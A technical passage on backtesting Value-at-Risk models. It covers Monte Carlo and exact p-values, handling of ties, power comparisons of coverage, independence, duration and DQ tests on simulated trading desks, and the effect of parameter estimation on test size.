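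Kaszyński, Kamiński and Pankratz (2020), in *Assessment of the size of VaR backtests for small samples*, argue against judging a test's size at a single nominal level. When violations are few, the size changes in jumps, so the size at the 10% level may differ sharply from the size at a level close to it. They compare the whole distribution of p-values with the uniform distribution that an ideal test would give. Kupiec's tests of the violation count and Christoffersen's joint test deviated markedly from uniform. Kupiec's test of the time until the first violation and Haas's discrete Weibull test performed best. Good size alone is a weak reason to choose a test, however, since Kupiec's first-violation test has almost no power.

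### Dufour's method

Ranking an observed statistic among simulated ones dates from the 1950s and 1960s. Dufour extended the method to statistics that can have tied values, which are common among violation counts. The following steps test a record of $T$ days at coverage level $p$.

1. Compute the statistic for the actual record and call it $S_0$.
2. Simulate $N$ records, each consisting of $T$ independent draws that equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.
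3. Compute the same statistic for each simulated record, which gives $S_1, \dots, S_N$.
4. Draw $N+1$ independent numbers $U_0, U_1, \dots, U_N$ from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
5. Compute the share $G$ of simulated statistics that beat the observed one, using the uniform numbers to settle ties:

$$G = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{S_i \le S_0\} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{S_i = S_0\}\,\mathbf{1}\{U_i \ge U_0\}.$$

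6. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p_{MC} = \frac{N G + 1}{N+1},$$

and the test rejects at level $\alpha$ if $p_{MC} \le \alpha$.

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The first two terms of $G$ give the share of simulated statistics strictly above $S_0$. The last term adds the share that equal $S_0$ and have a uniform number of at least $U_0$.

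The method gives the right size for any $N$, and the proof is short. If the null hypothesis is true, the actual record and the simulated ones are $N+1$ independent strings of Bernoulli($p$) draws, and the same formula turns each string into a statistic. The pairs $(S_i, U_i)$ are then $N+1$ draws from a single distribution. No two of them tie, because two uniform numbers coincide with probability zero. Since nothing distinguishes the observed pair from the others, its rank from the top is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to $N+1$. That rank is $NG+1$, the number of simulated pairs that beat it plus one, so $p_{MC}$ is the rank divided by $N+1$. Hence

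$$P(p_{MC} \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(N+1) \rfloor}{N+1},$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down to a whole number. The argument does not even need independence. It is enough that the statistics are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if someone reorders them.

The test's size equals $\alpha$ if and only if $\alpha(N+1)$ is a whole number, which is why testers choose $N = 99$, 999 or 9,999. At the 5% level with $N = 100$, $\alpha(N+1)$ is 5.05, which rounds down to 5, so the size is $5/101$, or 4.95%. With $N = 10$, the smallest possible p-value is $1/11$, so the test cannot reject at 5%.

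### A case with nineteen simulations

A 5% test needs at least $N = 19$ simulated records. Bank A's five violations in 250 days give a Kupiec statistic of 1.96. Suppose a tester simulates 19 records and gets these invented results.

| Violations in the simulated record | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of simulated records | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kupiec statistic | 5.03 | 1.18 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 1.96 | 3.56 |

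Three simulated statistics exceed 1.96, two from records without violations and one from the record with six. The record with five violations ties at 1.96. If $U_0 = 0.62$ and the tied record's draw is 0.35, the tie does not count, so $NG = 3$ and $p_{MC} = 4/20 = 20\%$. If the draw were 0.80, the p-value would be 25%. The chi-squared p-value is 16%, so five violations are weak evidence by all three p-values.

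Bank B's joint Markov statistic is 21.03, and almost certainly none of the 19 simulated records would come close to it. The p-value would then be $1/20$, and the test would reject at the 5% level. But 19 simulations cannot give a p-value below 5%, so a tester could not tell B from a much milder case by the p-value alone.

### How many simulations to run

A larger $N$ makes the test's decision depend less on the random draws in the simulation, though it does not make the size more accurate. Let $\pi$ be the p-value that unlimited simulations would give. Each simulated statistic exceeds the observed one with probability $\pi$, so the number that do is binomial. Dufour uses this to calculate how often the Monte Carlo decision differs from the one based on $\pi$. The table gives the probability of rejection at the 5% level.

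| Simulations $N$ | Ideal p-value 1% | Ideal p-value 4% | Ideal p-value 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 83% | 46% | 14% |
| 99 | over 99% | 64% | 3% |
| 999 | nearly 100% | 93% | nearly 0% |
| 9,999 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

Dufour writes that long simulations typically add rather little power, and *Ordinal Distributional Change and Conservative Transition Benchmarks* (2026), which applies the method to confidence regions, makes the same distinction between validity and power. For one bank's record, though, a 46% chance of rejection where the ideal test always rejects is a poor basis for a decision. A computer can simulate 9,999 short strings of zeros and ones in seconds, so there is no reason to use only 19.

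Berkowitz and colleagues applied Monte Carlo p-values to real records from four trading desks, and the correction changed the results. The third desk had one violation in 623 days and the fourth had four. The chi-squared values below follow from the paper's statistics.

| Desk | Test | Statistic | Chi-squared p-value | Monte Carlo p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Markov, joint | 6.85 | 3.3% | 1.8% |
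| Third | Logit DQ | 7.56 | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| Fourth | Logit DQ | 4.10 | 25% | 18% |
| Fourth | Ljung–Box, five lags | 38.57 | 1 in 3 million | 0.9% |

The logit DQ test rejects the third desk's forecasts at the 5% level only with the simulated p-value, as expected when the chi-squared cutoff is too high. For the Ljung–Box test, the chi-squared p-value is close to zero, and the simulated p-value is larger but still significant.

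### When the tie-breaker decides

With discrete statistics, the outcome can depend on the uniform numbers, so two supervisors testing the same record could reach opposite verdicts. Suppose a bank has no violations in 250 days. Under Kupiec's test, its statistic ties with those of the 8.1% of simulated records that also have none, and only the 1.4% with seven or more violations have a larger one. However many simulations the tester runs, $p_{MC}$ can land anywhere between 1.4% and 9.5%, depending on $U_0$, and the test rejects at the 5% level 45% of the time.

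That randomness makes the size exact, since 1.4% plus 45% of 8.1% is 5%. One can instead count every tie against rejection by replacing $G$ with the share of simulated statistics at or above $S_0$. Dufour proves that the size then stays at or below $\alpha$. For Kupiec's test on one year, it falls to 1.4%, because the test then rejects only at seven or more violations.

Random tie-breaking gives all the tests the same size, which is needed to compare their power. A supervisor assessing one bank cannot easily defend a decision that depends on a random number, but can report both ends of the range, 1.4% and 9.5%, and reject only if both are below the significance level.

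Software can also miss ties, because the logit DQ statistic comes from a numerical search. Two records that should give the same value may differ in the tenth decimal place, and the program then ranks them by rounding error. Rounding the statistics before comparing them avoids this.

### Records on which the statistic cannot be computed

In the size study, Berkowitz and colleagues could compute the logit DQ statistic for 91.9% of the simulated one-year records at 1% coverage. The other 8.1% had no violations. They could compute the geometric test for 71.2% of the records and the Weibull test for 69.0%, since both need at least two violations. With 500 days, they could compute the logit statistic for 99.4% of records.

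Their size figures also imply that they left the failures out or treated them as passes. The joint Markov statistic of a record without violations, taken as a limit, is 5.0, above the 10% cutoff of 4.61. If they had counted these records as rejections, the test's size would have been at least 8.1%, but they report 5.0%.

The treatment of simulated records without violations can change the test's result. For example, a year with four violations, two of them on neighbouring days, has a joint Markov statistic of 4.89. If the tester discards simulated records without violations, about 4% of the remaining ones have a statistic of at least 4.89, and the test rejects at the 5% level. If the tester instead assigns those records their limiting value of 5.0, they all exceed 4.89, the p-value rises to about 12%, and the test does not reject. The chi-squared p-value is 8.7%.

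Either rule is valid if the tester applies it to the actual record as well as the simulated ones. Discarding restricts the test to years with at least one violation, so it can never reject a model for having none. Using the limit keeps every record, but years without violations then take up much of the upper part of the distribution. Kaszyński and colleagues use limits for the count tests. For gaps between violations, they add an artificial violation just before the record starts and another just after it ends, so that every record has at least one gap. A tester should fix the rule in advance, because one who picks it after seeing the record can choose between p-values of 4% and 12%.

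### An unknown violation rate

The proof that Monte Carlo p-values are exact requires that the tester can simulate from the null hypothesis. This is possible under correct conditional coverage, which fixes the probability of every sequence of violations. Independence alone leaves the violation rate unspecified. If a bank's true rate is 3%, its independence statistic has a different distribution than it does in records simulated at 1%.

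Dufour calls such an unknown quantity a nuisance parameter. His general remedy, the maximized Monte Carlo test, repeats the simulation for every value the parameter could take and keeps the largest p-value. The test never rejects too often, but it may reject too rarely.

A simpler method works for testing independence. If violations are independent and occur at a constant rate, every arrangement of the observed number of violations is equally likely, whatever the rate. The tester can shuffle the observed zeros and ones $N$ times, compute the statistic for each shuffle, and rank the observed statistic among the results. These statistics are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, so the proof applies unchanged.

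Shuffling also shows that the chi-squared distribution can be accurate when the statistic is a likelihood ratio. For a 250-day record with one neighbouring pair of violations, the chi-squared p-values of the independence test are 0.6%, 2.0%, 4.3% and 7.6% with two, three, four and five violations, while unlimited shuffling gives 0.8%, 2.4%, 4.7% and 7.8%. The chi-squared p-values of the linear DQ test, which reacts to the same pairs, were wrong by factors of hundreds to millions.

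### Forecasts that react to violations

Berkowitz and colleagues list the absence of nuisance parameters under a correct risk model as an advantage of the method, since the violations are then independent draws with known probability. This is true of any statistic that uses only the violations. But the logit DQ statistic also uses the forecasts $q_t$, and the null hypothesis does not determine how they change from day to day or respond to past results.

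The simplest approach is to keep the bank's actual forecasts and simulate only the violations. This would be exact if the forecasts never responded to the desk's results, but real forecasts do. A large loss on Monday is a violation and also lowers Tuesday's forecast, so the actual $q_t$ depends on earlier violations. The simulated violations are unrelated to $q_t$, so the actual and simulated records no longer come from the same distribution and the proof no longer holds.

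The error can be in either direction. Suppose a correct forecast is −12 million dollars on the day after a violation and −10 million on all other days. Then $q_t$ adds no information beyond $I_{t-1}$, so including it in the logit does not improve the fit, and the statistic for the actual record equals Christoffersen's joint statistic. In the simulated records, the −12 million days fall at random relative to the simulated violations, so $q_t$ is an extra predictor and can only improve the fit. The simulated statistics are therefore too large, and the test rejects correct models too rarely.

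Suppose instead that a violation lowers the forecast for weeks, with the effect fading by 5% a day. The violation lowers later forecasts, and so the year's average, but not the forecast for its own day. In a 250-day record, the forecast on violation days would therefore be about 0.2 standard deviations above the year's average. Nobody could have used this pattern to predict a violation, because the average was not known until the year ended, but in the regression it counts as weak evidence of predictability. The simulated records lack the pattern, so the p-value comes out slightly too low. This is a known problem in other regressions with lagged predictors, and it shrinks as the record grows.

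The size study does not measure either effect, because its GARCH forecasts were independent of the violations by design. Its 4.6% figure applies to a bank whose forecasts do not depend on its own losses.

A tester with access to the bank's model can avoid the problem by simulating the whole process. Each day, the program draws an outcome from the distribution that the model forecasts, records whether it is a violation, and feeds the outcome back into the model to get the next forecast. If the model is right in every respect, the simulated forecasts depend on simulated violations just as the real ones depend on real violations, and the p-value is exact. However, this method requires a stronger null hypothesis and the bank's entire forecast distribution, and estimated parameters add a further source of error. A supervisor who has only the VaR figures and the outcomes can still run the logit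 test, but its Monte Carlo p-value is then a good approximation rather than exact.

### Exact p-values without simulation

For statistics that use only violations, a computer can calculate the p-value without drawing random numbers. A 250-day record has more than $10^{75}$ possible strings of zeros and ones, too many to list. But Christoffersen's statistics depend on only four facts about a string: whether the first day was a violation, whether the last day was, how many violations there were, and how many directly followed another. These four facts have at most about 125,000 combinations.

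The calculation uses dynamic programming to go through the record one day at a time, keeping the probability of each combination so far. Each day, it splits every combination into a branch with a violation (probability $p$) and a branch without (probability $1-p$), then adds the probabilities of branches that arrive at the same combination. After the last day, it computes the statistic for each combination and adds up the probabilities of those whose statistic is at least as large as the actual record's.

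The R package ExactVaRTest implements it for Christoffersen's independence and joint tests, and uses the binomial distribution for Kupiec's. The package's manual, CRAN's *Exact Finite-Sample Value-at-Risk Back-Testing*, lists no DQ test, and a method based on counting combinations could not easily include one because the forecasts change every day. According to the help page *backtest_lr* (2025), the function assumes a violation probability of 5% unless the user supplies another, so testing a 1% VaR with the default setting tests the wrong hypothesis.

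An exact p-value counts ties in full, so the test's size is at or below the nominal 5%. With 250 days at 1% coverage, the exact version of Christoffersen's joint test rejects a correct model in 2.9% of years if it assigns records without violations the statistic's limiting value of 5.0. The advantage of an exact p-value is that everyone who runs the test on the same record gets the same answer.

### Chi-squared values in a 2026 backtest

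Researchers still use chi-squared p-values for short records. In *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns*, Alswaidan, Jin and Varner (2026) forecast the VaR of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, with a model in which the market moves between a few unobserved regimes, each with its own distribution of returns. They tested the forecasts on 572 days, from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared them with forecasts from two other methods. They used the linear DQ test with four lags and took its p-values from the chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom. These are their results at 1% coverage, where a correct model would have 5.7 violations on average.

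| Forecasts | Violations | Independence statistic | DQ p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, 3 regimes | 9 | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Hidden Markov model, 18 regimes | 9 | 2.36 | 0.02 |
| Filtered bootstrap | 8 | 2.81 | 0.04 |
| CAViaR | 6 | 3.97 | 0.01 |

Alswaidan and colleagues point out that only the three-regime model avoided rejection by the DQ test. But each independence statistic in the table equals the value that exactly one pair of neighbouring violations would give for that number of violations. The CAViaR forecasts had almost exactly the expected number of violations, and their one neighbouring pair contributes about 15 to a DQ statistic of about 17.

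When a 1% model is correct, about 10% of 572-day records have at most seven violations, with two of them within four days of each other. The DQ statistic exceeds its 5% cutoff of 12.59 in every such record, so the test's true size is at least 10%, twice its nominal level. The p-value of 0.01 reported for the CAViaR forecasts should be at least 0.04, because about 4% of correct records have five or fewer violations with two that close together, and their DQ statistics are even higher.

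Even the independence test gives a different result when the p-value comes from shuffling. The CAViaR statistic of 3.97 exceeds the chi-squared cutoff of 3.84, with a p-value of 4.6%. But if six violations fall at random in 572 days, at least two fall on consecutive days 5.2% of the time, so a test based on shuffling would not reject at the 5% level.

Alswaidan and colleagues acknowledge that their 1% tests have little power with 572 days of data, and they rely on the DQ test because they regard it as more powerful. Some of its extra rejections come from its inflated size, so they would occur even if the forecasts were correct. The results at 5% coverage, where each model has 24 to 35 violations, are more reliable, and the lowest DQ p-value among them is 0.16.

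## How often each test detects a bad model

Once Monte Carlo p-values give every test the same rate of false rejections, a tester can compare how often the tests reject a wrong model. Which test does so most often depends on how the model is wrong. Berkowitz and colleagues chose a fault that many banks share, which is using Historical Simulation on profits whose volatility changes over time.

### Four simulated trading desks

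They started from real data, the daily profits and 1% VaR forecasts of four trading desks at a large international bank between 2001 and mid-2004. To each desk's profits they fitted an asymmetric GARCH model with Student-t shocks, which produce extreme days more often than normal shocks do. If $z_t$ is the day's shock in standard deviations, the next day's variance is

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \omega + \alpha\,\sigma_t^2\,(z_t-\theta)^2 + \beta\,\sigma_t^2.$$

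When the parameter $\theta$ is positive, a loss raises tomorrow's volatility more than an equal gain does. The sum $\alpha(1+\theta^2)+\beta$, called the persistence, is the share of a change in variance that remains a day later. Ziggel and colleagues convert the persistence of the four desks into half-lives of 8, 117, 9 and 58 days.

Berkowitz and colleagues then simulated profits from each fitted model and forecast them with 250-day Historical Simulation. They generated 10,000 records for each desk and record length, computed every p-value from 9,999 simulations and rejected at the 10% level. A test that rejects faulty forecasts no more often than correct ones would therefore reject about 10% of the records. The table gives the rejection rates for six of the tests.

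| Test | Desk 1, 1% VaR, 250 days | Desk 1, 1% VaR, 1,500 days | Desk 3, 1% VaR, 250 days | Desk 3, 1% VaR, 1,500 days | Desk 4, 5% VaR, 250 days | Desk 4, 5% VaR, 1,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit DQ | 42% | 74% | 33% | 69% | 59% | 84% |
| Ljung–Box, five lags | 32% | 60% | 12% | 13% | 39% | 82% |
| Geometric durations | 33% | 41% | 14% | 4% | 45% | 94% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 33% | 59% | 11% | 15% | 41% | 73% |
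| Markov, joint | 19% | 20% | 7% | 3% | 33% | 36% |
| Kupiec | 13% | 2% | 7% | 0.5% | 35% | 13% |

These figures come from the October 2008 working paper. In the 2011 journal article, Berkowitz and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion, that the logit DQ test performs best and that duration tests also do well in many cases.

### Why the tests rank this way

Kupiec's test loses power as the record grows. On desk 1 its power falls from 13% to 2%, well below the 10% rate at which it would reject a correct model. Under Historical Simulation, each violation lowers the forecast for up to a year, which makes further violations less likely. Over a long record, this keeps the number of violations closer to its expected value than it would be if violations were independent. Escanciano and Pei (2012), in *Pitfalls in backtesting Historical Simulation VaR models*, proved that the coverage test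 is inconsistent against Historical Simulation, meaning that its power does not approach 100% however long the record, and that this power can stay below the nominal level. The same holds for filtered Historical Simulation, which rescales past results by their volatility.

In a short record, the number of violations can still be far from what is expected. Desk 4's volatility has a half-life of 58 days, so a calm or turbulent spell can fill much of a year, and Kupiec's test rejects 35% of the desk's one-year records at 5% coverage. Over six years, spells with too many violations and spells with too few largely cancel out.

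The Markov test's power stays near 20% on desk 1 at every record length, partly because it checks only one-day dependence and most violations in a cluster are some days apart. The Ljung–Box test with five lags, which covers a trading week, does much better. However, the Ljung–Box test with a single lag also checks only one-day dependence, and its power rises from 20% to 45% as the record lengthens. The Markov test probably does worse because its joint statistic also includes a coverage component. Historical Simulation keeps that component small, but the cutoff still has to allow for it.

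On desk 3 only the logit DQ test has much power. The desk's estimated $\theta$ is −0.96, so a gain raises volatility more than a loss of the same size. If variance is at its long-run average and the day's shock is −2.5 standard deviations, roughly the desk's 1% quantile, the formula gives a next-day variance only 1% above average. After a gain of 2.5 standard deviations, it would be 26% above. Violations are losses, so on this desk they rarely signal higher volatility and barely cluster. A test that uses only past violations therefore has almost no clustering to detect.

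The logit DQ test also uses the forecast, and a Historical Simulation forecast is noisy even when volatility is constant. If the forecast is the third-lowest of 250 independent results from a fixed distribution, the true probability of a violation is below 0.33% in 5% of cases and above 2.5% in another 5%. The regression can detect this noise on every desk. Part of the measured power may instead come from the forecast's reaction to past violations, and this reaction can make even a correct forecast look slightly faulty in a finite record.

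At 5% coverage, the geometric duration test overtakes the logit DQ test in long records on desks 2 and 4. With 1,500 days, it rejects 90% of records on desk 2 and 94% on desk 4, while the logit DQ test rejects 82% and 84%. Violations are five times as common as at 1% coverage, so there are enough gaps to estimate how the chance of a violation falls with time since the last one. These two desks also have the most persistent volatility, with clusters that last for weeks or months. The duration test uses the time since the last violation, however long ago it was, whereas the logit DQ test uses only yesterday's violation and the forecast. The Weibull test, which treats the gaps as continuous, is much weaker than the geometric test and rejects 68% of records on desk 4.

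### The one-year figures

The power figures for one year of 1% forecasts are too favourable, because they leave out the records for which a test has no value. On desk 1 the logit DQ test had a value for 90% of the one-year records and the geometric test for 83%. If a supervisor treats the missing cases as passes, the logit test's power is 38% instead of 42%, and the geometric test's is 27% instead of 33%. The geometric test also seemed to lose power on desk 1 when the record grew from one year to two, but most of that loss disappears when missing cases count as passes, with rejection rates of 27% for one year and 26% for two.

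The logit test's lead in short records is also less secure than the table suggests. *Evaluating VaR Models with Desk-Level Data*, an earlier set of conference slides by Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier, gives its power on desk 1 as 13% at 250 days and 65% at 1,500. Both versions use the same two predictors in the logit test and report the same figures for the other tests, so the difference must come from how they implemented the logit test. In the slides, the geometric test beats the logit test on desks 2 and 4 at every record length, and they recommend using both. On desk 3, the logit test is far ahead of the others from 500 days on in both versions. Anyone who writes a new program for the test should simulate its power before relying on a published figure.

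### The desks' own records

Berkowitz and colleagues also applied the tests to the bank's actual forecasts. They ran eleven tests on each desk, but two duration tests had no value for desk 3, which leaves 42 results.

| Desk | Days | Violations | Expected | Tests that rejected at the 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 873 | 9 | 8.7 | None |
| 2 | 811 | 5 | 8.1 | Logit DQ with all four desks' forecasts |
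| 3 | 623 | 1 | 6.2 | Kupiec, joint Markov, logit DQ, a test using the VIX, both spectral tests |
| 4 | 623 | 4 | 6.2 | Ljung–Box with five lags, geometric durations |

They concluded that the VaR forecasts were inaccurate for three of the four desks, but the number of rejections alone does not establish this. If all the forecasts were correct, 42 tests at the 10% level would produce about four rejections on average, and the study had nine. The probability of nine or more would be 2% if the tests were independent, but they are not, because tests on the same desk share the same few violations. The Bonferroni correction, a stricter rule, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives a cutoff of 0.24%. The smallest p-value in the study is 0.9%, so no single result is significant at that cutoff.

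A tester who had chosen one test in advance would need a smaller correction for multiple testing. The logit DQ test gave p-values of 28%, 13%, 3.3% and 18% on the four desks. If all four models were correct and the desks independent, the smallest of four p-values would be 3.3% or lower about 13% of the time, so even desk 3 is not a clear failure by this test. Kupiec's p-value for desk 3 is 0.9%, and the same calculation gives 3.6%. The desks look worse together than any one does alone. Fisher's method, which combines independent p-values by adding their logarithms, gives a combined p-value of 3.1% for the four logit results. That figure is uncertain because desks at one bank trade at the same time and in related markets, so their p-values may not be independent.

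All six rejections for Desk 3 result from its having only one violation in 623 days. A correct model has a 1.4% chance of producing one or none. The forecasts were therefore too cautious, and a one-sided test for understated risk would not have rejected them. The cause may be steady income. The desk's average daily profit was larger than its standard deviation, and the average VaR forecast was 3.1 standard deviations below that average, compared with 2.33 for the 1% quantile of a normal distribution. A model that left out this income would set the VaR too low by about the difference.

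The evidence against desk 4 is weaker. The desk had four violations, and in a record with that many, one pair two to five days apart would produce a Ljung–Box statistic of about 38.6, the value observed. If four violations fall at random in 623 days, at least two of them come within five days of each other 9% of the time. The Monte Carlo p-value is much lower, at 0.9%, because most simulated records have more than four violations, and one close pair raises the statistic less when there are more violations. Shuffling the desk's own record would give a p-value of about 9%, barely a rejection at the 10% level.

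Desk 2's only rejection has a p-value of 4%. It may reflect a real fault that could not be detected from the desk's own record, but it is also one of 42 results, so it may be due to chance.

The bank's forecasts also predicted the size of daily profits and losses clearly better than simulated Historical Simulation did on three desks, and about as well on desk 4. Berkowitz and colleagues regressed the size of each day's profit or loss on the VaR forecast. On desk 1 the bank's forecast explained 3.6% of the variation, against 0.15% for Historical Simulation on simulated profits and 8.1% for the true quantile of the simulated model. Banks usually apply past market movements to current positions, so their forecasts respond when a desk takes on more risk, while the simulated forecasts used only past profits. The power in the simulation may therefore overstate how easily a test would detect a real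 bank's bad model.

### When Historical Simulation is not the fault

If a model's only fault is a violation rate that is constant but wrong, no test based on the violations is more powerful than a one-sided test of their count, because the count contains all the information about the rate. Ziggel and colleagues simulated such violations with a rate of 1.5% instead of the stated 1%. At the 5% level, their one-sided count test rejected 19% of one-year records and 45% of four-year records, while Kupiec's test rejected 9% and 30%. They did not include the logit DQ test in the comparison.

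Their other simulations used clustered violations. The faulty forecast in these was a constant, so the DQ test would lose the predictor that gave it power on desk 3. Their sum of squared gaps was the best test in many of these cases, though often by a small margin. With a volatility half-life of 40 days and four years of 1% forecasts, it rejected 18% of the records at the 5% level, compared with 15% for the polynomial duration test of Candelon and colleagues and 8% for the Markov test.

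The gap test does best when the violation rate drifts. In one case, Ziggel and colleagues set the rate for the four quarters of the record at 0%, 1.5%, 0.5% and 2%, which averages 1%. With 2,500 days, the gap test rejected 93% of the records at the 5% level, the polynomial test 82%, the Weibull test 44% and the Markov test 10%. Most testers will never have that much data, about ten years, for one model, and with 1,000 days the gap test rejected only 23%.

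*Backtesting VaR and ES under the magnifying glass* (Argyropoulos and Panopoulou, 2019) compares a wider set of tests, including linear DQ tests, on two faults. The paper simulates returns from a GARCH model with Student-t shocks and forecasts them with either 250-day Historical Simulation or a GARCH model with normal shocks. The normal model has nearly the right volatility but the wrong tail. With shocks like those in the paper, its 1% VaR has a true violation rate of about 1.4%, and a one-sided count test that rejects at six or more violations would detect the fault in about 15% of one-year records.

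The DQ tests, the polynomial duration tests and the tests of Ziggel and colleagues performed best for both faults. This agrees only partly with the earlier study, because each of the three is a family that includes a separate test of coverage. Their success against the normal model does not show that a dynamic regression detects it better than a count of violations does. Argyropoulos and Panopoulou also report rejection rates without adjusting each test to the correct size, so a test that rejects correct models too often looks more powerful than it is. The joint DQ tests have this problem at 1% coverage.

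In the simulations, the tests had low power on short records. With one year of 1% forecasts, nearly every test rejected Historical Simulation in only 5% to 20% of cases at the 5% level. More than 40% of those records had at most one violation. The pattern was the same in forecasts for the S&P 500 from 2011 to 2014. Over the full 1,000 days, most of the conditional coverage tests rejected Historical Simulation, but over the last 250 days almost none of the tests rejected any of the misspecified models at the higher confidence levels.

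### Separate tests or a joint test

Argyropoulos and Panopoulou recommend testing coverage and independence separately rather than jointly, using two years of data and an intermediate coverage level. Their main reason is that the joint tests rejected correct models at rates further from the nominal level, although they were slightly more powerful. In the S&P 500 data, they also found cases where a separate test rejected a faulty model and the joint test did not.

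Monte Carlo p-values resolve most concerns about size. Using separate tests also raises the chance of rejecting a correct model, to almost 10% for two independent tests at the 5% level. The main advantage of separate tests is that a rejection indicates what is wrong with the model, while a rejection by a joint test does not.

Whether a joint test has more power depends on whether the model has both faults. Ziggel and colleagues built a joint test that gives a weight $a$ to the violation count and $1-a$ to the gaps between violations. In one of their simulations, the model is a 5% VaR with both faults: its violation rate is too high on average and also drifts. With 1,000 days and a 5% significance level, the test of the count alone rejects 44% of the records and the test of the gaps alone rejects 26%, while the joint test with $a = 0.6$ rejects 54%.

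### Testing several coverage levels at once

All these tests record only whether each day was a violation, which wastes information when the bank can supply more. Kratz and colleagues use several quantiles instead. With four levels, their test divides the outcomes at the 2.5%, 1.875%, 1.25% and 0.625% quantiles. Over 250 days, a correct model puts an average of 243.75 outcomes above the highest quantile and 1.56 in each of the four tail cells. Pearson's statistic sums the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by its expected count, and has four degrees of freedom.

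Suppose a bank has five days below the 2.5% quantile, and all five are also below the 0.625% quantile. A count at the 2.5% level finds five violations where it expects 6.25, so the model passes. A count at the 1% level finds five where it expects 2.5, and the one-sided exact test passes that too. Pearson's statistic is

$$\frac{(245-243.75)^2}{243.75} + 3\times\frac{(0-1.5625)^2}{1.5625} + \frac{(5-1.5625)^2}{1.5625} = 12.3,$$

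against a cutoff of 9.49. Expected counts of 1.56 are too small for the chi-squared distribution to be reliable, so Kratz and colleagues also consider a correction due to Nass, which rescales the statistic and adjusts the degrees of freedom. It still rejects in this example. They found the correction more robust in its size, and a likelihood ratio version very powerful but slightly too ready to reject in small samples.

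A test of this kind ignores the dates of the losses. It is useful against a model with the wrong tail shape, such as a normal distribution for profits with frequent extremes. It should do poorly against Historical Simulation in long records, because the forecasts at every level come from the same moving window and the number of violations at each level tends to return to its expected value. Argyropoulos and Panopoulou included a multi-level test that does use timing. It is a version of the Ljung–Box test that also correlates violations at one level with earlier violations at another. It rejected Historical Simulation in up to 99% of the records at 5% coverage, but it also rejected correct forecasts far too often, so the 99% is a poor measure of its power.

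Gordy and McNeil let the tester choose how much each quantile level counts. In one of their examples, a day scores 0.25 if the loss exceeds the 1.5% quantile, another 0.5 if it exceeds the 1% quantile and another 0.25 if it exceeds the 0.5% quantile. Under a correct model, the daily score has mean 0.01 and variance 0.0080, so the total over 250 days has mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1.42. The test compares the actual total with these values. When they applied a range of such tests to ten bank trading portfolios, the results for some portfolios depended materially on the weights. They argue that a tester should choose weights to match the losses that matter most, not simply to maximise power.

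Gordy and McNeil also consider past VaR figures less reliable as predictors than the probabilities that the model gave to past results, because banks change their portfolios frequently. If $P_{t-1}$ is the forecast probability of a loss no larger than yesterday's, then $|2P_{t-1}-1|$ is close to 1 after an extreme gain or an extreme loss and close to 0 after an ordinary day. This predictor would suit a desk like simulated desk 3, where volatility rises after large gains, which the violation sequence does not record.

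## Estimated models, multi-day horizons and repeated testing

The tests described so far can give misleading results even when a bank's model is right. Under the null hypothesis, violations are independent and each has probability exactly $p$. These conditions no longer hold if the bank estimates the model's parameters from limited data or forecasts several days ahead. The p-value is also no longer valid if a supervisor repeats the test every day until it rejects.

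### Estimated parameters

Suppose a desk's daily profits are normal with mean zero, and the bank estimates their standard deviation from 250 days of results. The standard error of the estimate is about 4.5% of the true value. The 1% VaR has a true violation rate of 1.3% if the estimate is too low by that much, and 0.75% if it is too high by that much. A bank that never updates the estimate repeats the same error in every forecast, so a test over a long record will detect it.

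Escanciano and Olmo (2007), in *Backtesting Parametric Value-at-Risk with Estimation Risk*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2010, calculated how much this matters. Let $R$ be the number of days in the first estimation sample and $T$ the number of forecasts. In large samples, the sum of the deviations $I_t - p$, divided by $\sqrt{T}$, is still normal. For a model with one parameter, its variance is

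$$\sigma_u^2 = p(1-p) + 2\lambda_1 A\rho + \lambda_2 A^2 V.$$

The usual tests include only the first term. $A$ is the average change in the violation probability per unit change in the parameter, and $V$ is the variance of the estimation error, scaled by the number of estimation days. $\rho$ is the covariance between a day's violation indicator and that day's influence on the estimate. The weights depend on the ratio $s = T/R$ and on how the bank updates its estimate.

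| Updating | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | $s$ |
| Daily, from all past data | $1 - \ln(1+s)/s$ | $2\lambda_1$ |
| Daily, from the last $R$ days, $s \le 1$ | $s/2$ | $s - s^2/3$ |
| Daily, from the last $R$ days, $s > 1$ | $1 - 1/(2s)$ | $1 - 1/(3s)$ |

If the model is correctly specified and the bank estimates it by maximum likelihood, $A\rho$ equals $-A^2V$, and the extra terms reduce to $(\lambda_2 - 2\lambda_1)A^2V$. This expression is positive if the bank never updates its estimates, zero if it always uses all past data, and negative if it uses a moving window. A volatile stretch produces extra violations but also raises the estimated volatility, which makes later violations rarer.

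The same identity holds for a forecaster who uses the empirical quantile of past profits. The next table applies the formula to that forecaster and to one who estimates the standard deviation of a normal distribution. Both forecast the 5% quantile of independent profits drawn from an unchanging normal distribution, so both have a correct model. The figures are large-sample rejection rates for a two-sided coverage test at the 5% level.

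| Updating | Normal model, $T = R$ | Normal model, $T = 4R$ | Empirical quantile, $T = R$ | Empirical quantile, $T = 4R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.6% | 18.8% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| Daily, all past data | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Daily, last $R$ days | 3.9% | 2.3% | 1.6% | nearly 0% |

The bottom right corner is Historical Simulation, against which Kupiec's test also lost power in the longer simulated records.

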